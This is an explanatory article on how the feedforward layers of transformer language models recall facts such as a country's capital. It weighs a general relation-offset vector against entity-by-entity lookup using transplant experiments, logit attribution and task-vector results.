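# General relation offsets versus entity-by-entity lookup in the feedforward layers of language models

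## The question: one relation vector or a table of entities

Language models can answer many factual questions whose answers are not in the prompt. For example, GPT-2 continues "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The fact is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside neural networks, have traced much of this recall to the feedforward layers. They have not agreed on how those layers do it, and Dugan, Garcia and colleagues still described the mechanism of fact storage as unclear in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025).

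Feedforward layers might help a language model get from a country to its capital in two ways. A layer might add the same vector for every country, which is called a relation offset. Or the layers might store a separate answer for each country, so that the entry for Poland is no help with China. This is called per-entity lookup. The two accounts are less opposed than they look, because a relation offset can't by itself contain the information that Poland's capital is Warsaw. If adding the offset produces the right capital, the model must store that fact somewhere else.

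### From text to a prediction

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. In the smallest GPT-2, the list has 768 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with one attention layer and one feedforward layer. At each token position, every layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far.

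Attention moves information between positions by adding something computed from the vectors of earlier tokens to the stream of a later token. In the Poland prompt, attention has to bring information from both "capital" and "Poland" to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

After the last block the model compares the final residual stream h with the output vector u of every token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results), and it gives the token's score. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Because h is a sum of layer outputs, each score is a sum as well:

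score(u) = u·h = u·(token vector) + u·(output of layer 1) + … + u·(output of last layer)

This lets a researcher measure how much one layer contributed to the score for "Warsaw", by taking the dot product of Warsaw's output vector with that layer's output alone. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the technique under its usual name, direct logit attribution (a logit is a score before the softmax). Early decoding, which many papers call the logit lens, applies the output vectors to the whole stream at an intermediate layer to see which token scores highest at that point.

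### Feedforward layers as keys and values

A feedforward layer treats each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector x by one weight matrix, passes every entry of the result through a simple nonlinear function f, and multiplies by a second matrix. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed the reading of this arithmetic that later work took over. They treat each row k of the first matrix as a key and the matching row v of the second as its value, so that the layer computes

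FF(x) = f(k₁·x) v₁ + f(k₂·x) v₂ + … + f(kₙ·x) vₙ

Each dot product k·x measures how strongly the input matches a stored pattern. The function f turns the match into a weight; with ReLU, a common choice, negative matches get a weight of zero. The output is the weighted sum of the stored value vectors. In this view, a neuron is one key together with its value. Feedforward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, so they are an obvious place to look for stored facts.

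To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. For each key, they collected the 25 training passages that matched it best and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in the sixth layer responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases". Another, in the tenth layer, responded to sentences that express a "part of" relation, including one about an Indian delegation and one about *Toy Story*.

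The formula fits both accounts of how a model gets from Poland to Warsaw. If a key responds to Poland and its value favours Warsaw, the layer works as a table. But a key might instead respond to any question about capitals, like the tenth-layer key that responds to any "part of" sentence, and then every country gets the same value vector. Whether "key-value memories" in feedforward layers act as an offset or a lookup therefore depends on what the keys match.

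A fact doesn't need its own neuron either. In the same model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of examples the top token of the layer's summed output was not the top token of any single value vector. The keys are also harder to label than the military example suggests. *MemoryLLM* (2026) points out that a key deep in the network is matched against a mixture of everything earlier layers have added, and that mapping this mixture back to input words is not straightforward.

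### The bonus that every subject receives

The idea of a relation offset is older than transformers. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained word vectors on large text collections and found that arithmetic on them could answer analogy questions. For example, if you subtract the vector for France from the vector for Paris and add the vector for Germany, the nearest word other than those three should be Berlin. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, argue that transformers do something similar. Part of their evidence is that when they copied a feedforward output from a GPT-2 run on Poland into a run on China, it promoted "Beijing".

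Simple algebra limits what such a vector can do. Let x be the residual stream at the last position just before the layer adds its vector v, and suppose the model reads the result out directly. The score of a token with output vector u is then

u·(x + v) = u·x + u·v

The term u·v does not contain x, so the vector adds the same amount to the score of "Warsaw" for Poland, for China and for every other subject. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, derive the same result for probabilities. Adding v multiplies each token's probability by exp(u·v), before the softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to one. They apply this to single value vectors, each of which gives every token a fixed score that the input only scales.

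A comparison across two subjects makes the limit sharper. Take the lead of "Warsaw" over "Beijing" when the subject is Poland, and subtract the lead of "Warsaw" over "Beijing" when the subject is China. The result is

(u_Warsaw − u_Beijing)·(x_Poland − x_China)

and v has dropped out of it. A fixed vector therefore contributes nothing to the difference between Poland and China. Whatever singles out Warsaw for Poland must already be in u·x.

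An example with invented numbers shows how the vector can still succeed. Suppose it adds 6 to every capital's score and subtracts 2 from every country's score.

| Subject | Token | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | China | 10 | 8 |
| China | Beijing | 7 | **13** |
| China | Paris | 2 | 8 |
| Tuvalu | Tuvalu | 10 | 8 |
| Tuvalu | Funafuti | 2 | 8 |
| Tuvalu | Paris | 3 | **9** |

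For China, "Beijing" wins with 13. Before the vector was added, the model favoured "China", but "Beijing" already led the other capitals. For Tuvalu, "Paris" wrongly wins with 9, because it was one point ahead of "Funafuti" before the vector was added and stays one point ahead. Doubling the vector's strength does not help, since "Paris" then scores 15 and "Funafuti" 14. A vector could add more points to "Funafuti" than to other capitals, but "Funafuti" would then gain the same extra points when the question is about China. The vector can encode that Funafuti is a capital, or even that it is a capital the model tends to score too low, but not that it is the capital of Tuvalu. Merullo and colleagues report a real error of this type, in which GPT-2 with the copied vector gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia.

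### Normalization and later layers

The derivation assumes that the model reads out x + v unchanged. Real models differ in two ways, and only one seriously weakens the argument.

Most transformers normalize the stream before they compute the scores, by recentring it and dividing it by a measure of its size. The divisor differs between subjects, so the bonus varies somewhat too. But the same divisor applies to every token, so normalization preserves the order of the candidates for a given subject, apart from the effect of a small learned bias. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) accordingly treats the map from stream to scores as approximately linear.

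Later layers are a bigger problem. If a layer in the middle of the network adds v, every later layer takes x + v as its input, and those layers are not linear. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the feedforward formula with a bias, a constant added to each match before the function f. Suppose a neuron has a bias of −1.5, and its key has a match of 1 with the representation of Poland and a match of 1 with v. With either one alone, the total is −0.5 and ReLU returns zero. With both, the total is 0.5 and the neuron adds its value vector, which may well favour Warsaw. In such a model, v signals that the question is about capitals, and a table in a later layer supplies the answer. So a general vector that works when added mid-network is compatible with entity-by-entity lookup in later layers.

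Later components can also remove what earlier ones wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents this erasure in a four-layer model and shows that direct attribution is misleading when it ignores the erasure. Early decoding has a related weakness, since the same feature may be represented differently at different depths. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that early decoding fails to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The algebra is therefore most reliable for a vector that a model adds near its last layer, and less reliable the earlier the model adds it.

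### Where the memory of Warsaw could be

The memory could lie in the geometry of the vocabulary vectors. If training has placed the output vector of "Warsaw" closer to the representation of "Poland" than that of any other capital, then u·x is already higher for Warsaw, and a general vector only has to raise the scores of all capitals. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, examined this possibility for word vectors by splitting the analogy score in the same way. One term measures the similarity between the country and its capital, and the rest comes from the offset. The similarity term was the largest.

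They also asked how much of the offset is specific to correct pairs. Countries occupy one region of the vector space and capitals another, so the arrow from France to Beijing points in roughly the same direction as the arrow from China to Paris. For encyclopedic relations, which include capitals but also things like animal sounds, real pairs in word2vec vectors (the type Mikolov and colleagues introduced) had an average parallelism of 0.198, and scrambled pairs had 0.170. Most of the shared direction therefore runs from one class to the other. On a separate score for correct pairing, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, word2vec reached 0.559 on these relations and GPT-2's token vectors 0.513. This counts against the view that GPT-2's vocabulary alone contains a clean capital-of direction. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the geometry stores the facts, because the score measures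 whether offsets are parallel, while the vector arithmetic only requires the right capital to be the one closest to the result.

The subject representation may also hold the answer. By the time the model needs the answer, early layers have added to x, so x is no longer the plain token vector of "Poland". Geva, Bastings and co-workers proposed in 2023 that early feedforward layers enrich the subject with facts about it and that attention later extracts the relevant one. The online *Literature Review* of their study gives an example in which attention heads extract "Apple" from "Beats Music". In this account the model does look up each entity separately, but it does so early, at the position of the subject's name and possibly before it has processed the question. Something like this seems unavoidable for names of several tokens, because no single token of "Michael Jordan" means the basketball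 player. For that reason, the Google DeepMind team that studied how a model recalls athletes' sports looked for the lookup in early feedforward layers.

Finally, the memory could be in the weights of late feedforward layers, as in pure per-entity lookup. Some keys would match the combination of Poland and a question about capitals, and their values would make Warsaw a more likely output. The layer's output would then differ from country to country, so the algebra for a fixed vector would not apply.

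A model can use all of these stores at once, and it may use different ones for different countries. For example, the vocabulary geometry might be enough for France, while Tuvalu might need a late correction.

### Memorization, generalization and rules of thumb

How much a general mechanism can achieve also depends on the relation. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) draw the relevant distinctions in the fourth post of *Fact Finding*, the series that reports the athlete study. A task is pure memorization if seen examples don't help with unseen ones beyond showing the base rates of the answers. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers helps little in predicting which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. A model that has no information about Mitchell can only guess a team in proportion to how often each team comes up.

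Generalization is the opposite case, in which rules learned from seen examples give accurate answers on new ones. Memorization with rules of thumb falls between the two. English plurals are an example, since adding "s" gives the right form for most nouns, but a speaker has to memorize that "child" becomes "children". Nanda and colleagues also put in this middle category tasks where two facts about the same item are correlated, so that storing both together takes fewer resources than storing each separately.

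Capitals are a mixed case. A fixed vector can express the general rule that the answer to a capital question is a capital city, which has no exceptions. Knowing which city is mostly memorization, with a few rules of thumb, such as guessing a name similar to the country's. That works for Mexico City and Tunis but not for Canberra.

Nanda and colleagues argue that in a pure memorization task, a network's intermediate steps have no meaning beyond arbitrary combinations of features of individual examples, because a lookup table has no internal structure to explain. If they are right, a relation vector will be much easier to find than the memorized pairings, even in a model where the pairings take up most of the weights. Researchers could then find clear evidence of the vector and still know little about how much it contributes to the model's output.

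### What each account predicts

The table lists the predictions of the two accounts in their pure forms. A model could also combine them by looking up the country in early layers and adding a general vector in late ones. Such a model would match the offset column when researchers transplant the late vector, and the lookup column when they remove the early neurons. A result therefore applies to the layers tested, not necessarily to the whole model.

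| Test | Relation offset | Per-entity lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer: copy the layer's output from Poland to China | "Beijing" rises, if it already led among the capitals | "Warsaw" rises, whatever the new subject |
| Subjects that were not in the training facts | Correct if the representation already favours the answer, otherwise a wrong capital | No better than base rates |
| Reversed question, from Warsaw to its country | Subtracting the vector should lead back to Poland, if the pair is close in both directions | Needs a separate entry |
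| Removal of the neurons responsible | All countries lose their capitals together | One country or a few lose theirs |
| Parameter cost | One vector per relation, plus the cost of storing the pairings elsewhere | Grows with the number of facts |

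## Moving a feedforward output from one country to another

The main evidence for a general capital-of vector is an experiment on GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model. Merullo and colleagues copied a feedforward output from a run on Poland into a run on China. If that output had been an entry specific to Poland, it should have promoted "Warsaw", but "Beijing" became the model's top prediction.

### How the transplant works

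The Poland prompt contains one solved example, the capital of France, followed by a question about the capital of Poland. With early decoding, the top token is "Poland" up to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on (the layers are numbered 0 to 23). Merullo and colleagues found the same order, subject first and answer later, in models as large as BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters.

The switch to "Warsaw" comes when layer 19's feedforward layer adds its output, so they saved that output as their candidate for a "capital of" function. To test it, they needed text that leads the model to predict a country without hinting at capitals. They put a country after three random words and repeated the pattern, as in "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model continues the pattern, so "China" is the top token in the residual stream at the last position.

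Merullo and colleagues then replaced the outputs of feedforward layers 18 to 23, all the remaining feedforward layers in the model, with the saved vector. The attention layers ran as usual. The researchers repeated the test with one vector that capitalizes the first letter of a word and another that puts a verb into the past tense. Each vector came from a single prompt. They tested the capital-city vector on 248 countries and territories, and also on US states, which are a different kind of subject from the one in the original prompt.

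### Results and errors

The table gives their results. A dash means that they report no separate figure.

| Task | Typical rank of the right answer, before and after | Right answer comes first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 10th → 3rd | 21.3% | about 37% |
| US state capitals | 17th → 4th | – | about 20% |
| Uppercasing | 5th → – | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Past tense, regular verbs | 7th → 3rd | 7.8% (all verbs) | about 19% |
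| Past tense, irregular verbs | 6th → 3rd | – | about 22% |

The ranks come from the mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the rank over all test items, so a few very good cases can dominate. If one capital out of ten ranked first and the other nine ranked 1,000th, the average would be about 0.1, which corresponds to a rank of 10th. The shares in the other columns are easier to interpret. The vector put the right capital first for about a fifth of the world's countries and had almost no effect for more than a third. For the remaining two-fifths or so, the capital moved up but did not reach first place.

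When the vector failed to produce the correct capital, the top token was usually still the country. Sometimes it was an unrelated city, as when the model gave Vienna for Armenia. A stronger vector could help where the country stayed on top, but not with Armenia, because it would raise the scores of Vienna and Yerevan by the same amount.

Merullo and colleagues think the failure rate is highest for world capitals because the model did not strongly associate some countries, such as those that rarely appear in its training text, with their capitals. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that something other than the vector holds the association.

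Tokenization causes errors too. GPT-2 encodes "purple" as one token but splits "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple", so the uppercasing vector has to change the prediction from a colour to a fragment that begins many other words. Merullo and colleagues tested the vector on 100 words whose capitalized form is a single token and 100 whose capitalized form splits, and it worked much less well on the second group. The names of rare capital cities are also more likely to split, so some of the failures on capitals may come more from tokenization than from missing knowledge.

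The vector's success rate is a poor guide to how much of a relation a rule can cover. The vector does best on uppercasing, but on the strictest measure it does worst on the past tense, which is also mostly regular, with a success rate of 7.8%.

### Limits of the intervention

The experiment required some tuning by hand. When Merullo and colleagues replaced only one feedforward layer, the rank of the right answer improved by roughly the same amount whichever layer they chose from 18 onwards, but the answer did not reach the top. They had to replace several layers, and they chose 18 to 23 because that range gave good results. They suggest that the model itself moves gradually towards the answer over several layers. This may be right, but the transplant inserts the same layer-19 vector six times where the model would have added six different outputs. The experiment therefore shows the effect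 of adding the vector six times, while the model adds it only once on the Poland prompt.

The procedure also did not carry over well to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It had a strong effect on uppercasing, but only a very weak positive effect on capitals and a weak one on the past tense. Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-J may solve these tasks in a less general way than GPT-2 does, or that the right layers for the intervention may differ between models. Their data are consistent with both explanations. If the first is correct, the general vector would be a peculiarity of one small model.

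Replacing feedforward layers 19 to 23 of GPT-2 Medium with the capital vector also raised accuracy on ordinary questions without a solved example, from 5.6% to 33.0%. Some of this gain comes from format, because the vector makes the model name a city straight away. Without it, the model tends to answer with a full sentence beginning with "The", which the scoring counts as wrong.

Another part of the gain may not come from the vector. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2 models and found that the final layer suppresses correct answers in favour of frequent words. When they blocked this suppression in GPT-2 small, the probability of the right capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%. Merullo's transplant may also have removed some of this suppression, because it overwrites the last feedforward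 layer, which contributes to it. A run with the same layers switched off and no vector added would separate the two effects. Merullo and colleagues used the unmodified model as the control for the nonsense text.

### Where Beijing came from

Transplanting the layer's output from one prompt about Poland raised the correct capitals of many other countries, and even of US states, so that output is not a lookup entry for Poland. It may still carry a little information specific to Warsaw, since the reported figures cover only the correct capital and not how much "Warsaw" rose.

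In this experiment every feedforward layer from 18 onwards produced the same vector for every country, so the transplanted vector also could not have worked by prompting a later feedforward layer to look up Beijing. When the right capital ranked first after the transplant, the information must have come from the earlier layers, the attention layers or the vocabulary vectors.

That conclusion applies only to the countries where the transplant succeeded. For the other four-fifths, the model may depend on late feedforward layers that the transplant overwrote, or it may be unable to produce the capital even without the transplant. GPT-2 Medium surely cannot produce all 248 capitals, so the 21.3% success rate should not be compared with a maximum of 100%.

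Before the intervention, the right capital already ranked about 10th in a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, even though the text contained nothing about capitals. The vector therefore only had to raise it a few places. Even allowing for the way the average is computed, "Beijing" must often have scored high simply because "China" was in the residual stream. Early layers could also have contributed, because the nonsense text contains the word "China" twice. The feedforward layers at those positions may have added facts about China, which attention then copied to the end.

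Lv and colleagues found that the weights of one attention head in GPT-2 small, combined with the vocabulary vectors, encode some country-capital pairs. They tested 15 countries with 15 question templates. In this model, the country appears at layer 9 and the capital overtakes it at layer 10. The head is in layer 9 and moves information from the country's name to the last position. When they multiplied a country's representation by the head's weights and decoded the result, correct capitals were among the five highest tokens. For some countries this worked even with the token vector before any layer had processed it.

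For the feedforward layer that follows in layer 10, they fitted a simple formula:

feedforward output ≈ b + weighted sum of the attention head outputs + weight × (stream entering the layer)

The vector b is the same for every prompt, so it is a relation offset in the strict sense. Lv and colleagues projected it onto the plane that contains the output vectors of a country and its capital. In that plane, the direction of b closely matched the direction from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946 (1 would be a perfect match), or 0.821 in GPT-2 Large. This supports Merullo's account, but the measure ignores the length of b and any part of b outside the plane. The full output of the layer had a similarity of only 0.361. Because b does not vary, the particular city has to come from elsewhere, and the layer-9 head is one of the components that supply it.

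*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns Merullo's account into a mathematical model that represents a relation separately from the pairs it contains. Each relation has a direction a and contains two pairs, which differ in the sign of a second direction b. (This b is unrelated to Lv's fixed vector.) The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A country's vector is 0.1a + b, its capital's vector is a + b, and the other capital's vector is a − b. The model has to find a from the prompt and add it to the country's vector, which gives 1.1a + b.

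If all output vectors have the same length, the scores before and after the addition are as follows:

| Token | Score for 0.1a + b | Score for 1.1a + b |
|---|---|---|
| The country | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Its capital | 0.78 | **1.48** |
| The other capital | −0.64 | 0.07 |

The capital overtakes the country, as in the transplant. Its lead over the other capital is 1.41 both before and after, as the fixed-bonus argument implies. This country is paired with this capital entirely through b, which both vectors share from the start. Bu and colleagues fix these vectors in advance and train only the weights that retrieve a, so their model never has to learn which capital belongs to which country.

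Bu and colleagues prove that training on question-and-answer sentences lets the model retrieve the vector a almost cleanly, with an error that can become arbitrarily small. Training on plain lists of words and answers produces a vector that still contains some of b, and the error stays constant. The clean vector also works for pairs that were not in training, provided the country and the capital share a new b. The model thus generalizes the step from country to capital, but not the knowledge of which capital belongs to which country. Bu and colleagues limit their claim to some recall tasks with single-token answers.

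### What removing the layers shows

Merullo and colleagues also studied when feedforward layers matter by comparing prompts that require the model to recall something from training with prompts that contain the answer. For capitals, the second kind of prompt states that the capital of Poland is Warsaw before asking the question. With this prompt, early decoding moves directly to "Warsaw", and "Poland" is never the top token.

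The two versions of the coloured-objects task differ by a single letter. The prompt lists objects with their colours in lower case and asks for the colour of one of them. If the answer in the solved example is "Silver", the model has to turn "brown" into "Brown", which is not in the text. If the answer is "silver", the model can copy "brown".

They then removed feedforward layers from the top of the model downwards. Removing 24 of them from BLOOM, 39 billion parameters in all, lowered accuracy by 17 points on the copying version and by 73 points, to 1%, on the version with a capital letter. The pattern was similar for capital cities and in all six models, which suggests that late feedforward layers contribute mostly to answers the model has to recall or transform and only a little to answers it can copy.

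The two BLOOM figures, though often relevant to discussions of factual memory, come from an uppercasing task, where "recall" means knowing that a capital B goes with a small b. Even for capital cities, removing the feedforward layers would not distinguish an offset from a lookup, because accuracy would fall whether the layers add a general vector or hold a lookup table.

A further test, on uppercasing, is more informative. Removing the top third of GPT-2 Medium's feedforward layers, about a fifth of all its parameters, reduced accuracy on the capital-letter version from 41% to 4.5%. Putting the uppercasing vector in place of those layers raised accuracy to 29.5%, so a single vector recovered most of the loss. Subtracting the vector produced lower-case answers. However, uppercasing is close to a pure rule, so the removed layers had little to memorize.

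The division in which feedforward layers recall and attention copies is also too simple. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) examines prompts where the memorized answer conflicts with one in the text. It identifies some attention heads that consistently push the model towards the memorized answer and others that push it towards the one in the text. The layer-9 head in GPT-2 small is further evidence against the division.

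### Relations where the pattern does not appear

Capitals suit the vector arithmetic because each country has one capital and each capital belongs to one country. Merullo and colleagues tried six more relations on GPT-2 Medium. In three of them, several subjects can share an answer (country to language, person to nationality, animal to type of animal). For these, the subject did not become prominent in the middle layers before the answer appeared, which they take as a sign that the model does not use the vector arithmetic there. Noun plurals, one of the three one-to-one relations they added, also gave mostly negative results.

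GPT-2 Medium still did well on some of these tasks. It answered 71.2% of the language questions and 73.2% of the nationality questions correctly, but got 12.0% right when turning adjectives into their "un-" forms, a one-to-one task that did show the pattern. The model therefore has another way of recalling facts that works at least as well.

Shared answers are difficult for strict vector arithmetic. If Austria + v and Germany + v both had to equal "German" exactly, Austria and Germany would need identical vectors. But a language model only has to give "German" the highest score, so adding the same v could still work for both countries. The pattern's absence was observed in GPT-2 Medium and does not follow from the algebra. The evidence also relies on early decoding, which can miss information.

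Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, studied another relation of this kind, from countries to continents, in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. In Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, they took the difference between the model's states for two countries at the end of the question and removed the part that encodes the continent. They then reversed what remained, so that the state pointed towards the other country. This changed both the answer and the continent information that later layers produced. So the middle layers seem to use the identity of the country to retrieve its continent, which looks more like a lookup than a shared offset. Llama showed no sustained effect under the same criteria.

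### Later models

None of the later studies discussed here repeats the transplant on a model from 2025 or 2026. Two of them test something close to it. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) recorded the internal state of Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, for each word placed after a short phrase such as "She travelled to". They then used these states to compute Athens − Greece + China, and counted the result as correct if its nearest neighbour among the words in the task was Beijing.

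This kind of arithmetic succeeded 47% of the time with the raw states, and 80% of the time when Feucht and colleagues first multiplied each state by the combined weights of 80 attention heads that copy the meaning of words. On capitals, the arithmetic then did as well as the model itself did when given five solved examples. They also reduced the transformation from 4,096 dimensions to 256 without losing accuracy.

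The shared offset therefore also exists in a larger model, but it is much clearer in the part of the state that carries meaning than in the whole state. The 80% doesn't isolate the effect of the offset, because China and Beijing may already be close in that subspace. It would help to know how often Beijing is the nearest capital to China in that subspace before the offset is added. Feucht and colleagues also found that the arithmetic failed for opposites, as they expected, and for several many-to-one tasks.

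The second study, *MicroLens* (2026), examines the order in which Gemma-3-4B-it produces the subject and the answer. Its two-step questions name a city and ask for the capital of the state or country that contains it. For US cities, the state became readable before its capital 92% of the time. For cities elsewhere, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier 77% of the time, as it would if the model had memorized a direct link from the city to the capital. When the model failed, it mostly gave the state or country instead of the capital, such as "Switzerland" for Zurich.

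These questions differ from Merullo's because the prompt doesn't include the country, but they show that a model can recall a capital without its country first becoming prominent. They also show that a model may handle US states and countries differently even when the questions have the same form. If so, a vector transplant that works for states would be weak evidence about countries.

### What a single added vector can compute

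Some relations cannot be represented by any relation offset. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) proves this with opposites. If adding v turns "big" into "small" and adding v again turns "small" into "big", then adding v twice changes nothing. So v must be zero, and "big" and "small" must have the same vector, which is false. The same argument applies to every relation that leads back to its starting point when repeated.

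Yet in the same work, the researchers find single vectors that make a model produce opposites. They average the outputs of certain attention heads over prompts with solved examples, and add the result to the residual stream of a prompt without examples. These function vectors work best in early and middle layers and have almost no effect in late ones, whereas Merullo's vectors work in late layers and do little in early ones. If a function vector were an ordinary offset, it would also work when added late, because the residual stream would carry it to the end from any layer. The researchers conclude that the vector triggers nonlinear computation in the middle layers, which produces the answer. They also built a vector that promotes the same words by the same amounts as the original, and it performed poorly.

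Merullo's GPT-2 vector acts close to the output, leaving few later layers that could look up the answer. Its success is therefore clearer evidence for an offset than the success of a function vector.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, derive a different limit. Their task vector is the model's whole state at the end of a prompt with solved examples, such as "hot → cold, up → down", which they insert into a new prompt like "big →". They propose that it acts as one artificial example, a mixture of the real ones. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, a single example with input x₁ and output y₁ leads to the following prediction for a new input x:

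prediction = y₁ (x₁·x)

The bracket is a single number, so every prediction is a multiple of y₁ and the map has rank one. Such a map can handle a task that runs in both directions only if the task is copying or negation. If it turns x into y and y into x, both must lie on the line through y₁, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the map twice gives c²x, which must equal x, so c is 1 or −1.

Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B by mixing a task with its reverse. The task vector converted lowercase letters to uppercase with 91% accuracy and uppercase to lowercase with 99%. When the prompts mixed both directions, its accuracy fell to 55%, about chance, while the model with the examples in its prompt scored 100%. The vector could still lead to the right letter, but it did not distinguish uppercase from lowercase. For translation and verb forms, prompting with examples also worked less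 well in the mixed version, so the contrast is less clear there.

The task vector still worked for opposites after the mixing, with 73% accuracy compared with 83% for the examples. Dong and colleagues explain this as the negation case, in which the vectors for the two words of a pair point in opposite directions. Adding an offset cannot produce opposites, but multiplying by a rank-one matrix can, so the two proofs don't contradict each other. In a related theorem, *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) shows that a new task cannot be learned from states confined to the span of the task vectors if the best predictor for that task needs more dimensions than the span has.

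Taken literally, the rank-one limit would also rule out mapping countries to their capitals, because every country would receive a multiple of the same output. But in Llama-13B, a single task vector raised accuracy on knowledge tasks from 6.9% to 68.8% on prompts without examples. Unlike the simplified transformer, Llama-13B has feedforward layers and facts from earlier training, so the vector can identify the task while the trained weights and the representation of the subject provide the individual answers.

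## Does a feedforward layer promote one answer or a class of answers

Direct logit attribution measures which answers each layer raises on an ordinary prompt, without changing anything in the model. It measures a layer's output in the prompt that produced it, whereas the transplant into the China prompt tested what a saved output does in a different prompt. If a layer holds an entry for Poland, its output should raise "Warsaw" above the other capitals. If the layer adds a relation offset, its output should raise capitals as a group, whatever the country.

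### Splitting a score into shares

To measure how much each component contributes to a token's score, researchers run the model once and save every component's output at the last position. They divide each output by the scaling factor that the final normalization applied in that run, then take its dot product with the output vectors of the candidate answers. They usually also subtract the average over the vocabulary, because adding the same amount to every token's score doesn't change the probabilities.

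To tell one answer from a class of answers, it helps to compare the shares within the class:

selectivity = share for the right answer − average share for the other answers of the same type

A lookup layer should have positive selectivity for many different countries. A fixed vector can also have positive selectivity for France by favouring Paris, but this lowers its total selectivity for the other countries by the same amount. Ignoring normalization, its average selectivity is exactly zero over a set of countries whose capitals are the candidates, because each capital's contribution is added once as the right answer and subtracted once, in total, as a wrong answer for the other countries.

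Many studies measure the lead of the right answer over one wrong answer of the same type, such as "Warsaw" over "Beijing". This comparison also cancels out any boost that both capitals receive, so it can help explain why the model picks Warsaw but not why it names a capital at all.

### Four contributions to one fact

*Summing Up the Facts*, by Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, addresses both questions. They used the open model Pythia-2.8b and 106 prompts on ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They kept only prompts where the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. For each prompt they listed two kinds of wrong answer: other facts about the subject, such as Rome, and other answers of the relation's type, such as Spain.

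Each of the parallel heads in an attention layer outputs a weighted sum over the earlier tokens, so the researchers could split a head's contribution to the right answer's score by source token, for example between "Colosseum" and "country". They called a head a subject head if, on average, over ten times as much of its contribution came from the subject's tokens as from the relation's tokens. Relation heads have the opposite ratio, and mixed heads fall in between.

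| Component | What it raises | Share of the right answer's score | Rise in loss on capital prompts without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the subject, relevant or not | 18% | 67% |
| Relation heads | Many answers of the relation's type | 24% | 206% |
| Mixed heads | Both, with the right answer ahead | 27% | 91% |
| Feedforward layers | Many answers of the relation's type | 30% | 223% |

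The shares cover all relations and exclude several components that lowered the right answer's score. To measure the rise in loss (the model's prediction error), the researchers cut only the direct path from a group of components to the output, because later layers tend to compensate when a component is removed entirely.

Subject heads depend on the subject and barely on the question. One promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about his country. Relation heads do the opposite. The strongest one for the country relation ranked "France" only 11th on the Eiffel Tower prompt, behind "territory", "England" and "Netherlands".

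The feedforward layers at the last position behaved like relation heads. They promoted many answers of the right type, and on average the correct answer gained less than the other answers the researchers checked. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, "Niger", the first piece of "Burkina Faso", and "Georgia" gained the most, and "France" was not in the top 50. On the prompt about England's capital, "Budapest" and "Oslo" gained the most, and "London" was not in the top 50. The pattern of gains hardly changed from one subject to another.

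Birmingham, Cincinnati and Omaha also rank high on the capital question, so the class seems to be cities in general, and something else has to narrow it down to capitals. About ten of the top 50 are names of English towns, so the feedforward outputs may contain a little information about England. One prompt can't settle that, since several of the names also belong to American towns.

Replacing the feedforward outputs at the last position with those from a prompt about another athlete did not, on average, make the model worse at naming the sport. For some other relations, the feedforward outputs at that position did carry information about the subject to later layers, and the researchers did not explain those cases.

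Later work has built on these findings more than it has retested them. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, adopt the additive picture and the split by source token. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of four Llama and Qwen models to recognize which of five relations a text expressed. Classifiers using the outputs of individual attention heads were about 90% accurate, and passing those outputs through the feedforward layer did not improve accuracy. This supports the claim that attention delivers the relation to the last position, but it can't show whether feedforward layers favour the right answer.

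The answer may also differ in larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham while attending only to the relation's words. When they blocked attention from those words back to the athlete's name, the head promoted the same sports for every athlete, showing that it had relied on information about the athlete that had already reached the word "sport".

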